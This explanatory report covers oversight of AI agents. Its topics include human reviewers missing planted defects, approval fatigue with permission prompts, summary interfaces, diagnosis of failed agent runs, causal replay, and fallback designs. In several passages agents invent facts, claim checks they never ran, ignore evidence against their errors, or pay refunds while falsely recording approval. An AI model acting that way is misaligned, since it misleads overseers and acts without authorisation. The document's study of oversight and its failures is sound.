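In 29 of the 43 misses, participants never examined a risk specific to the task. They had usually done some extra checking, though, so an instruction to "check more carefully" might only have led to more general checks. Some participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests. This can help only if the person understands what the tests cover.

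An employee at the shop makes a general check by rereading the agent's explanation and finding it sensible. To test the decision, the employee must compare the date on the courier's receipt with the return deadline. Each alarm should therefore show which requirement the agent may have violated and link to the original record that could settle the question. Dissanayake and colleagues suggested similar support for programmers but did not test it.

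Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into correcting the program, so the difference does not show that longer reviews alone would help. Still, the shop could raise the threshold and use the time saved for more thorough reviews. The 39 hours needed for 585 short reviews would allow almost 14 minutes for each of 169 alarms.

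### How quickly attention fades

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24. When they had completed one correct task in between, they resolved 1 of 11, though those 11 cases came from just six people. Across the study, participants caught about four in ten silent defects both before and after a visible failure. The evidence does not establish how quickly alertness fades.

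Participants found 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Before the second round, they had seen how their first three programs performed. They made additional checks about equally often in both rounds, but those checks revealed the defect more often in the second. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, or they may have improved through practice. One participant suspected a trap after learning of a failure. The study does not report how often participants wrongly changed correct programs, so the improvement could reflect better detection, greater suspicion, or both.

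Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who reported more experience with AI agents did no better. At the shop, knowing the refund policy may therefore be more useful for reviewing claims than experience with the agent.

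The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in a task where the program wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes. The programs were short and participants knew they were in a study, so refund employees could do better or worse.

### Why people accept plausible work

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had not checked its work. People checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the system had been doing well. Some knew they were checking too little. Others realised this only later, including one who became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

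Checking less can be sensible when mistakes are rare and do little harm, but a silent defect gives no sign that more checking is needed. A user's activity also does not prove that they are paying attention, since they can keep approving steps and asking for corrections while looking only at whether the final result seems to work.

Showing people everything an agent did may not help them either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps alongside screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used it to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a young person and estimated it. Only three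 participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

Participants found the long record of steps repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. A longer record would not have solved that problem, since the participant had already noticed a reason for doubt and did not follow it up.

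### Approval fatigue

Agents that ask permission before acting give people many chances to stop a mistake, but people may get so used to approving requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in its earlier account. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. People may also reject an error-free plan because they prefer another approach. To measure attention, researchers need requests that people ought to reject.

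Anthropic commissioned such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Their detection rate, 13.6% overall as mentioned earlier, fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's performance did not decline.

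Human testers added little to the monitor in this test. The monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

Those figures may not apply to people protecting their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose from an accident. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its monitor could replace manual approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

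Users also find ways to avoid frequent requests. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users give it more autonomy, which may reflect fatigue but also justified trust, since they know more about what the agent can do.

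The shop has the same problem with R1 if employees approve hundreds of large refunds a day and almost all are correct. Raising the limit above €200 would reduce the number of requests, but more money would be refunded without human approval. The shop should make that decision openly, rather than keep a low limit that creates more requests than employees can review carefully.

### Explanations and interfaces

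Replacing a long record with a shorter explanation might help reviewers. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of Magentic-UI's work. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second presented its reasoning in text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family was not bringing guests.

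| Summary | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Twelve people took part, and each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments suggest another reason. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can make a sensible plan easy to see while hiding a mistake in one of its steps.

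The researchers then linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this interface with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original. However, the published figures imply that participants detected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was lower with the original only because participants using it rejected two correct answers.

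The new interface saved time but did not help participants detect more errors. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 using the original interface. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.64 with the original.

Green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The interface marked a requirement as complete if the agent had recorded it as complete, even when the record was wrong. The shop could make the same mistake by displaying "return confirmed" because the agent wrote that it had checked the receipt. It should show the employee the receipt itself. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, original evidence also worked better than the AI's verdict, at least at first.

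These were small studies, and participants could use a browser to repeat the task. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work. The interfaces might therefore make more of a difference when people have less time, but might also lead to more over-reliance.

### Independent judgement, fewer alarms and rotation

An organisation can try to prevent over-reliance by making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. At the shop, an employee could read the customer's message, the order and the courier's receipt, then record a decision before seeing the agent's.

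*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It compares AI that recommends an answer with hypothesis-driven AI, which presents evidence about possible answers without choosing one. With hypothesis-driven AI, people required about as much evidence before deciding as they did without AI, but this does not show that they detected more errors.

Independent review also takes time because an employee who decides a claim from the beginning repeats much of the agent's work. The shop therefore cannot review all 10,000 claims this way, but it could do so for large refunds and a random sample of alarms. The extra time may be worthwhile if employees using this method catch more known errors without overturning more correct decisions.

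Fewer false alarms would reduce the workload, but their effect on attention is less clear. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell as people answered more requests, which is consistent with the idea that many harmless requests weaken attention. But the experiment did not compare people who received many false alarms with people who received few, so the rise from 40% to 60% in the shop's example remains an assumption.

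Rotation might also help if employees become less attentive during a shift. Anthropic's results give a reason to test it, since the testers performed better early in their sessions. But even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so bringing in a fresh person would not have solved most of the problem. A new shift also might not restore the attention of employees who have learned over several months that almost every alarm is false.

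The shop could instead place known errors among the alarms to keep reviewers alert. The experiment with silent defects suggests that a visible mistake may help reviewers with the next case, but the benefit might disappear after a single correct case. If so, the shop would need to plant errors so often that reviewers would spend much of their time on them.

### Making the work better

Long-term oversight also depends on whether people can tolerate the work. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

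The workshops led to twelve recommendations for oversight interfaces. They cover how interesting the work is, whether overseers understand their task and see the results of their efforts, how much freedom and contact with other people they have, and how heavy their workload is. Because the recommendations are based on discussions and theories of job design, they are suggestions to test rather than proven ways to catch more errors.

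Faas and colleagues tried several of these ideas with the eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant for three months. For roughly the last three weeks, the tutors had an interface with five new features, and the researchers also changed the assistant itself:

- A filter let tutors choose conversations by features such as length.
- They could save conversations for later.
- They could share conversations with other tutors.
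- An inbox gave them comments on their feedback.
- They could send messages to students.
- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' earlier feedback.

Tutors particularly valued the filter and the chance to share conversations. All but one gave higher ratings for mastery, which includes understanding the task and having an effect, and the other tutor's rating did not change. But all but one rated their connection with other people the same or lower, even though they liked sharing conversations. The study did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's errors. It recorded how eight people felt about the work, and several changes happened at once.

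Better working conditions may still improve detection over a longer period. Tutors described reading similar conversations as tedious, and one eventually no longer wanted to read them. An employee who feels the same about refund claims is unlikely to keep reviewing them carefully. But an interface that makes the work more interesting can also distort what people check. If it lets employees choose their own claims, they may leave the dull ones unread. The shop could let them choose some claims and assign them others at random.

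The tutors also lacked a common standard for good answers. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Tutors asked for shared guidance, which a better interface could display but not create. Similarly, if the refund policy doesn't define damage, one employee may confirm an alarm that another dismisses, with no way to tell who is wrong.

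## Finding the cause of a violation

Once an employee confirms an alarm, the shop knows that something violated a requirement, but not what. For ordinary software, engineers can look for the cause by reasoning from a description of what each component should do. Nobody can describe the inside of a language model that way, so people diagnosing AI systems also compare error rates, read traces and rerun failed tasks.

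### Diagnosis from a model of the system

Suppose the agent pays €340 on order 5512, but the approval tool showed the employee order 5521. This violates R1. When they work, the three components involved behave as follows:

- The agent requests approval for the order it intends to pay, then tells the payment service to pay that order.
- The approval tool shows the employee the order named in the request.
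- The payment service pays the order named by the agent.

If all three components had worked, the employee would have seen the order that the shop paid. At least one of them must therefore be faulty, and a fault in any one would explain what happened.

This way of reasoning is called model-based diagnosis, and the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave it its standard logical form in 1987. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make the description of the system consistent with the observations. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, a paper for the 2026 SAFECOMP conference, state the condition in logic. Let SD be the description of the system, OBS the observations, and f<sub>*c*</sub> the statement that component *c* is faulty. A set Δ is a diagnosis if

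SD ∧ OBS ∧ (f<sub>*c*</sub> for every *c* in Δ) ∧ (¬f<sub>*c*</sub> for every other *c*)

can be true, and if no smaller set contained in Δ passes the same test. The shop has three diagnoses: {agent}, {approval tool} and {payment service}. The set {agent, approval tool} is also consistent with the observations, but it is not minimal.

Another observation can rule out some of the diagnoses. Suppose the trace shows that the agent requested approval for order 5512. A working tool would have displayed 5512, but this one displayed 5521, so it must be faulty, and {approval tool} is the only diagnosis left.

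### An email that never went out

Wang, McIlraith and colleagues combined this kind of reasoning with the goal models described earlier. A task has failed if it ran when its precondition was false or did not produce its effect. An AND goal fails if anything directly below it fails, while an OR goal fails only if everything directly below it does. Engineers can also apply these rules downwards. If an AND goal has failed, something below it must have failed too, even if nobody monitored the parts.

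Their log from the email program SquirrelMail has twelve entries:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user has entered the web address |
| 2 | Task: load the login form |
| 3 | The form is correct |
| 4 | There is no mail server error |
| 5 | Task: log in |
| 6 | The login key is correct |
| 7 | Task: show the form for writing an email |
| 8 | Task: enter the form |
| 9 | Task: start webmail |
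| 10 | Webmail has not started |
| 11 | Task: send the message |
| 12 | No email has gone out |

The tasks at times 7, 8 and 9 belong to one AND goal, which is to show the page for writing an email. Its precondition, a correct login key, was true at time 6. Its effect, that webmail has started, was false at time 10, so the goal failed. The log has no separate checks on the three tasks, so any of them could be responsible. As noted earlier, sending the message failed as well. This leaves three candidate explanations:

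- Showing the form failed, and so did sending the message.
- Entering the form failed, and so did sending the message.
- Starting webmail failed, and so did sending the message.

To find such explanations automatically, the software translates the goal tree, the failure rules and the log into one logical formula. It also adds the rule that a fact such as "webmail has started" can change only through a task or goal able to change it. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values that make the formula true. Each solution is a possible explanation. After finding one, the software excludes it and runs the solver again, until no solutions are left.

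Any one or more of the three tasks could have failed, which makes seven possible combinations. The number of combinations can grow exponentially in a large model, so the software lists each unmonitored suspect once instead of every combination.

Every explanation includes sending the message, but the problem began earlier. If an engineer only stopped the program from sending messages when webmail wasn't running, the user still couldn't send an email.

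### How much to monitor

A check after each of the three tasks would have shown which one failed, but every check slows the program. Wang, McIlraith and colleagues studied this trade-off on a simulated cash machine with 5,000 lines of code. They planted an error in the task that updates the account balance, then diagnosed it with increasingly detailed monitoring.

| Goals and tasks monitored | Candidate sets | Average time per set (seconds) | Total diagnosis time (seconds) |
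|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.051 | 1.032 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.058 | 0.876 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.071 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.392 |

When only the top goal was monitored, almost any task could have been at fault. Monitoring eleven goals and tasks narrowed the possible causes to the planted error. Each set took longer to find because the formula was larger, but there were fewer sets, so the total time fell from 1.03 to 0.39 seconds. These times exclude the load that monitoring puts on the cash machine, and the result comes from a single planted error.

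Wang, McIlraith and colleagues suggest monitoring only high-level goals while a program runs well, and monitoring in more detail below a goal after it fails. This works if the fault recurs, but a language model may behave differently the next time it receives the same claim. The shop should therefore record every tool call from the start, even if it does not check them all immediately.

The method assumes that the goal model is correct and finds every explanation within it that fits the log. If the shop's model leaves out the approval tool, the software cannot identify that tool as the cause, however detailed the log is, and may identify the agent instead.

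### Faults that did not cause the violation

A system can have several faults at once, and some may be unrelated to the violated requirement. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a room where one switch controls three lights. The requirement is that lights 1 and 2 are on whenever the switch is on. If only light 2 is on, lights 1 and 3 must both be broken. An ordinary diagnosis includes both faults, but only the fault in light 1 violates the requirement.

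The method removes a fault from the diagnosis and checks whether the requirement would still fail in a similar situation, one that keeps as many of the observations as needed but drops those that contradict the change. If light 3 worked, the requirement would still fail because of light 1, so the method discards the fault in light 3.

Whether a fault violates a requirement can depend on the circumstances. In another example, the light in a second room should come on only when a sensor detects motion. The light is broken, but nobody has moved, so the fault has not yet violated any requirement.

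Bozzano and colleagues tested the method on simulated household circuits and power generators. It removed irrelevant faults in 24% to 80% of the diagnoses, depending on the system. Preparing a system for diagnosis took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough to guide an automatic response.

The method assumes that the requirement holds when nothing is faulty, and that adding a fault never fixes a violation. It also examines only a single moment, so the shop could not apply it directly to R1, which concerns the order of events. Bozzano and colleagues plan to extend it to such rules. The shop can still ask the same question by hand. For example, if the language detector was down on the day of an unapproved refund, it needs repair, but a working detector would not have stopped the payment.

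### Dividing a rise in errors among changes in the data

R2 can fail without a broken component. The agent may be the same as last month while the claims have changed. In the following invented case, customers have begun to return more electronics, and the agent has become worse at deciding those claims:

| | Share of claims before | Share of claims now | Error rate before | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
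| Clothing | 90% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Electronics | 10% | 25% | 3% | 5% |

The overall error rate has risen from 0.75% to 1.625%, an increase of 0.875 percentage points. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, begin with a standard way to split such an increase:

E<sub>1</sub>[ℓ] − E<sub>0</sub>[ℓ] = (E<sub>1</sub>[Z<sub>0</sub>] − E<sub>0</sub>[Z<sub>0</sub>]) + E<sub>1</sub>[Z<sub>1</sub> − Z<sub>0</sub>]

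Here ℓ is the error on a claim, E<sub>0</sub> and E<sub>1</sub> are averages over the old and new claims, and Z<sub>0</sub> and Z<sub>1</sub> are the old and new error rates for each kind of claim. The first part is the effect of the new mix of claims at the old error rates. With 75% clothing and 25% electronics, the old rates would give 1.125%, so the mix accounts for 0.375 percentage points. The change in error rates accounts for the other 0.5 points.

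The split depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the error rates change first, the overall rate rises from 0.75% to 0.95%, so the new rates account for only 0.2 points and the new mix for the other 0.675. The order matters because the two changes reinforce each other, with the agent now making more errors on a kind of claim that has also become more common.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by averaging each change's effect over every possible order. The average is called the Shapley value, a term from game theory. In the shop's case, it assigns 0.525 points to the mix and 0.35 to the error rates. The mix is therefore the main cause under the Shapley value, whereas the error rates are the main cause under the formula above. For R2, it is more useful to consider each change alone. The new mix alone would have raised the error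 rate to 1.125%, violating the 1% limit, while the new error rates alone would have raised it to 0.95%, within the limit.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, left out many older patients, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age (0.0108 of 0.0366 on their error measure). They then added older patients to the training data, and the drop shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining with the 250 available Southern records.

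The method needs a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which others) and data that includes all of those variables. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that data alone is not enough by describing two situations that produce exactly the same loss of performance but have different causes. So someone who knows how the data arises has to supply the graph.

Singh, Xia and colleagues avoid this requirement and also look for groups whose poor results don't show up in an average. A model might be 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, yet much worse for some patients. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large group has suffered an unacceptable loss in performance. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain that loss. SHIFT keeps an explanation if the test fails to reject it, so with little data it may keep several wrong ones. An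 expert then has to check which explanation is the real cause.

The model itself may also have changed. *TRACE* (2026) covers the case where a retrained model replaces an older one and performs differently on the original population. It separates the effect of the model change from that of the data change.

All these calculations require reliable error rates. If the shop has audited 100 recent electronics claims and found 5 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 2% to 11%. That includes the old rate of 3%, so the agent may not have become worse. Even a precise calculation only narrows the problem to electronics claims. Employees still have to read the wrong decisions to find the cause, such as an outdated return period.

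### Where errors enter an agent's run

In a single failed run, the visible failure may come long after the error that caused it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of the trace might conclude that the agent gives up too slowly, and miss the earlier error.

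They studied the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier to find where such errors begin. The runs came from six systems, which worked mostly on research questions. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of all 95 runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact or the result of a check it had not performed.

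As reported earlier, 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error, and agents did not use it in 88% of those runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, such as a false belief or a wrong entry in a plan, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. An investigator who finds the first failed retry should therefore also check what the agent believed before it.

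The language model Claude annotated these traces, and Wang, Wen and colleagues did not measure how much people would agree with its annotations. They did compare them with existing human labels for the 88 Who&When runs. Claude's label was within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. Claude placed the error earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest deviation that led to it.

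The percentages may also differ for agents like the shop's. The sample was not random, and none of the runs changed a shared or outside system, whereas a refund agent moves money.

### Crashes that earlier labels blamed on agents

Wang, Wen and colleagues also found a problem in the Who&When labels. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of the 25 cases and another agent in 21, most often the web-browsing agent.

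A simple text search of the original traces finds the crashes, so this finding does not depend on Claude's judgment. Some of the agents may have made mistakes before the crash, so some of the labels may be right. But the labelers had no category for a failure of the surrounding software, so they could only choose an agent. An incomplete goal model causes the same problem, because the true cause is not on its list of possible causes.

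*Verifying the Verifiers* adds such a category for programming tests by separating agents' errors from defects in the tasks. Human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. An AI judge that could run the code and its tests reached 0.83.

Giving an AI judge the same instructions as people can also bring its labels closer to theirs. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examines labels for mistakes in models' reasoning on problems in eleven languages. One model's labels agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.147, which rose to 0.636 when the model received the instructions that the people had used. Two rounds of human labels agreed at 0.659. The shop should therefore give employees and AI judges the same written definitions of each cause, including causes outside the agent.

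### How often software finds the responsible step

Reading a long trace takes time, so researchers have built software to identify the step responsible for a failure. It usually looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that early methods found this error in only about 14% of Who&When runs.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps rely on which earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent left a film out of a comparison at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The table contained the missing film, so DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

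The results below are the best in each study. All of them require the exact step.

| Failures | Exact step found | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 6,257 runs with an inserted error | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| 300 runs with an inserted error | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| 184 natural failures (Who&When) | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| 218 natural failures (TraceElephant) | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
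| 1,140 long failed runs | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

*Who&When Pro* created the inserted errors by replaying a successful run up to some point and then introducing a single error, so the right answer is known. Real failures are often less clear-cut. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on both kinds of failure, retraining it for each collection. Part of the gap between the two results comes from length, since the runs with inserted errors average about 6 records and the natural failures about 27.

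Long runs also make the last test hard. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*LongRCA Bench*, 2026) collected runs in which the responsible step came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method they tested found that step in 13.2% of runs, and their own method found it in 24.1%. None of these studies used the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

Software can be useful even if it misses the exact step. On Who&When, a model simply asked to read the whole trace found the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA came within three steps in 71.7%. About two-thirds of these runs come from a system whose typical run has only ten steps, so coming within three steps is easier than it would be in longer runs.

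Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step. With the same underlying model, DeFA named the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When runs. But one agent may act many times, so a method can name the right agent and the wrong step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The refund shop has only one agent, so it needs to know the step. It can use software to suggest where an employee should start reading, but it should not change the agent based on that suggestion alone.

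### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A trace shows what happened before a failure, but not what would have happened otherwise, so patterns in finished runs can be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. In a collection of attacks on agents, responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the classified test cases. The 84.9% figure is therefore little evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

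To test a cause, investigators can restart the agent from a point before the failure and change one thing, as Anthropic's auditors did with their models. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as a cause if at least one replacement turns failure into success. This rule can count reasonable steps as causes, because a replacement such as "ask a manager" might make almost any run succeed.

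A language model's behaviour also varies from run to run. If the shop's agent pays without approval in 60% of unchanged replays, one good result after a change is weak evidence that the change made a difference, because 40% of unchanged replays also end well. Shah therefore compares the outcomes of many replays. The method can also divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only in combination, but the published tests use artificial examples with known causes.

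The replay has to start from the same situation as the original run, which is hard to ensure because a saved state can leave out part of that situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state several times, and the copies always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once they saved that too, every replay matched the original run.

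Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking the final result, which was the same every time. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show how much such differences change an agent's behaviour. Still, the shop should first replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original trace. If another company hosts the model, the shop may not be able to reproduce a run exactly, and would then have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many replays.

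If the agent has already paid a refund, the shop should restart from a point before the payment. If it instead corrected the agent's conversation history and continued from there, the history would no longer match the customer's account.

### A procedure for the refund shop

Suppose the agent pays €340 on order 5512 without approval. The shop first saves the trace, before a routine deletion or an update can destroy part of it. It also saves the logs of the approval tool and the payment service, and the versions of the model, the instructions and the refund policy that were in use. The replays will need a substitute for the payment service, so that no customer receives money twice.

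An employee then reads back from the payment to find the earliest deviation. The agent paid at step 9. At step 6, it wrote "approval confirmed", although no employee had approved anything. At step 5, the approval tool had returned only the word "complete" instead of an answer. At step 2, the customer had written that a colleague had already agreed to the refund. The agent's first false statement is at step 6, but the approval tool's ambiguous reply at step 5 is an earlier deviation.

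Next, the employee lists rival causes, including ones outside the agent. The customer's message may have misled the agent, or the tool's reply may have. The instructions may not cover a tool that doesn't answer, or a recent update to the model may have made it less careful. For each possible cause, the shop changes one thing and replays the run 20 times from just before the step where the change applies. It also runs 20 unchanged replays from the start. The results are invented:

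| Change | Replays in which the agent pays without approval |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| Remove the customer's statement about a colleague | 13 of 20 |
| Replace "complete" with "no approval recorded" | 1 of 20 |
| Tell the agent to hold a claim if the tool does not answer | 2 of 20 |
| Use the previous version of the model | 12 of 20 |

The unchanged replays usually reproduce the violation, so the test is informative. Changing the customer's statement or the model version makes little difference. Either a clear reply from the tool or a better instruction would probably have prevented the payment. The violation therefore has two causes, and the shop can remove either or both. Before accepting this explanation, the shop should try the same changes on other claims where the tool did not answer.

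Sometimes no change makes a clear difference. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system also varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately where it can, and records several causes or "unknown" if that does not isolate the cause. The shop should do the same, because guessing at a single cause could lead developers to train the model to work around a broken tool. It should also keep the trace in case a similar violation provides the missing evidence.

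## Intervening, and letting affected people challenge a decision

The shop often has to act before it knows the cause of a violation. Its agent decides about seven claims a minute, or about 400 in the hour an employee spends reading one trace. A temporary intervention can limit the damage until the diagnosis is complete.

An overseer with the power and knowledge to act still needs a suitable intervention. Gaube and colleagues note that it must be feasible at that moment, given its cost, its risks and the time left. The table compares the interventions available for the refund agent, starting with the one that affects the fewest claims.

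| Intervention | Time available | Who needs authority | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Until the payment goes out | The monitor, under a rule set in advance | A customer with a valid claim has to wait |
| Override one decision | Until the customer receives it | A trained employee | The employee may overturn a correct decision |
| Hand a claim to a person | Until the deadline for answering | An employee on duty | Claims pile up, or the employee lacks the background |
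| Switch to a simpler system | While the simpler system can still recover | The monitor for switching, a manager for switching back | Many claims take longer |
| Stop the service | Minutes, while errors continue | Someone on every shift | All customers wait, and some claims remain half finished |
| Undo effects | Hours or days, until people act on them | Finance and customer service staff | Customers may lose money they have already spent |
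| Retrain the agent | Days or weeks | The developers and the manager who approves releases | The new version may make new errors |
| Change the requirement | Weeks | Managers, after consulting customers | A weaker target may hide a failure |

The intervention should match the extent of the fault. If the agent misreads one receipt, an employee can override that decision. If it misreads every receipt from one courier, employees should take over all claims involving that courier. If nobody knows how far the problem extends, stopping the agent may be the safest choice.

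An intervention can also change the agent's next action without removing the fault. In failed runs, for example, agents retried a task but kept their false beliefs. The shop should check afterwards whether the errors have stopped.

### Falling back on a simpler system

Some systems cannot simply stop. An aircraft in flight needs something to keep flying it, so engineers build in a simpler controller that can take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of this design, called the Simplex architecture:

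- A high-performance controller does the work, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
- A safe controller performs simple operations, typically bringing the system to a halt.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it can be simple enough for engineers to verify.

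Run-time assurance is the wider term for designs that keep an unverified controller within safe limits during use. The US Air Force's F-16s, for example, have a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not react in time, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose a warehouse cart drives towards a wall at *v* = 4 metres per second, and its safe controller brakes at *a* = 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the distance every 0.5 seconds, and switching takes another 0.25 seconds. At constant speed, the monitor must switch if a check finds the cart closer to the wall than

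*d* = *v*(*t*<sub>check</sub> + *t*<sub>switch</sub>) + *v*²/(2*a*) = 4 × 0.75 + 16/4 = 7 metres

The cart needs 4 metres to brake, but it can travel 3 metres between one check and the moment the brakes respond to the next check. A designer who forgot these delays might set the limit at 4 metres. Even if a check happened at exactly that distance, the cart would be 3 metres from the wall when it began to brake and would hit it at 2 metres per second.

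The high-performance controller could also accelerate the cart before the switch. At 2 metres per second squared, the cart could reach 5.5 metres per second during the delay, which raises the limit to about 11.1 metres. Some monitors repeatedly compute every state the system could reach in the next moments, a method called real-time reachability, which is useful only if the computation finishes in time. A cautious limit also makes the cart brake in places where it could have driven on safely.

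In the traditional design, engineers prove in advance that the safe controller works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach in which the system can always return to the latest path it computed to be safe.

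The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the safe controller traditionally keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their design can return control to the neural controller and retrain it after an unsafe command. They applied it to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, among other systems.

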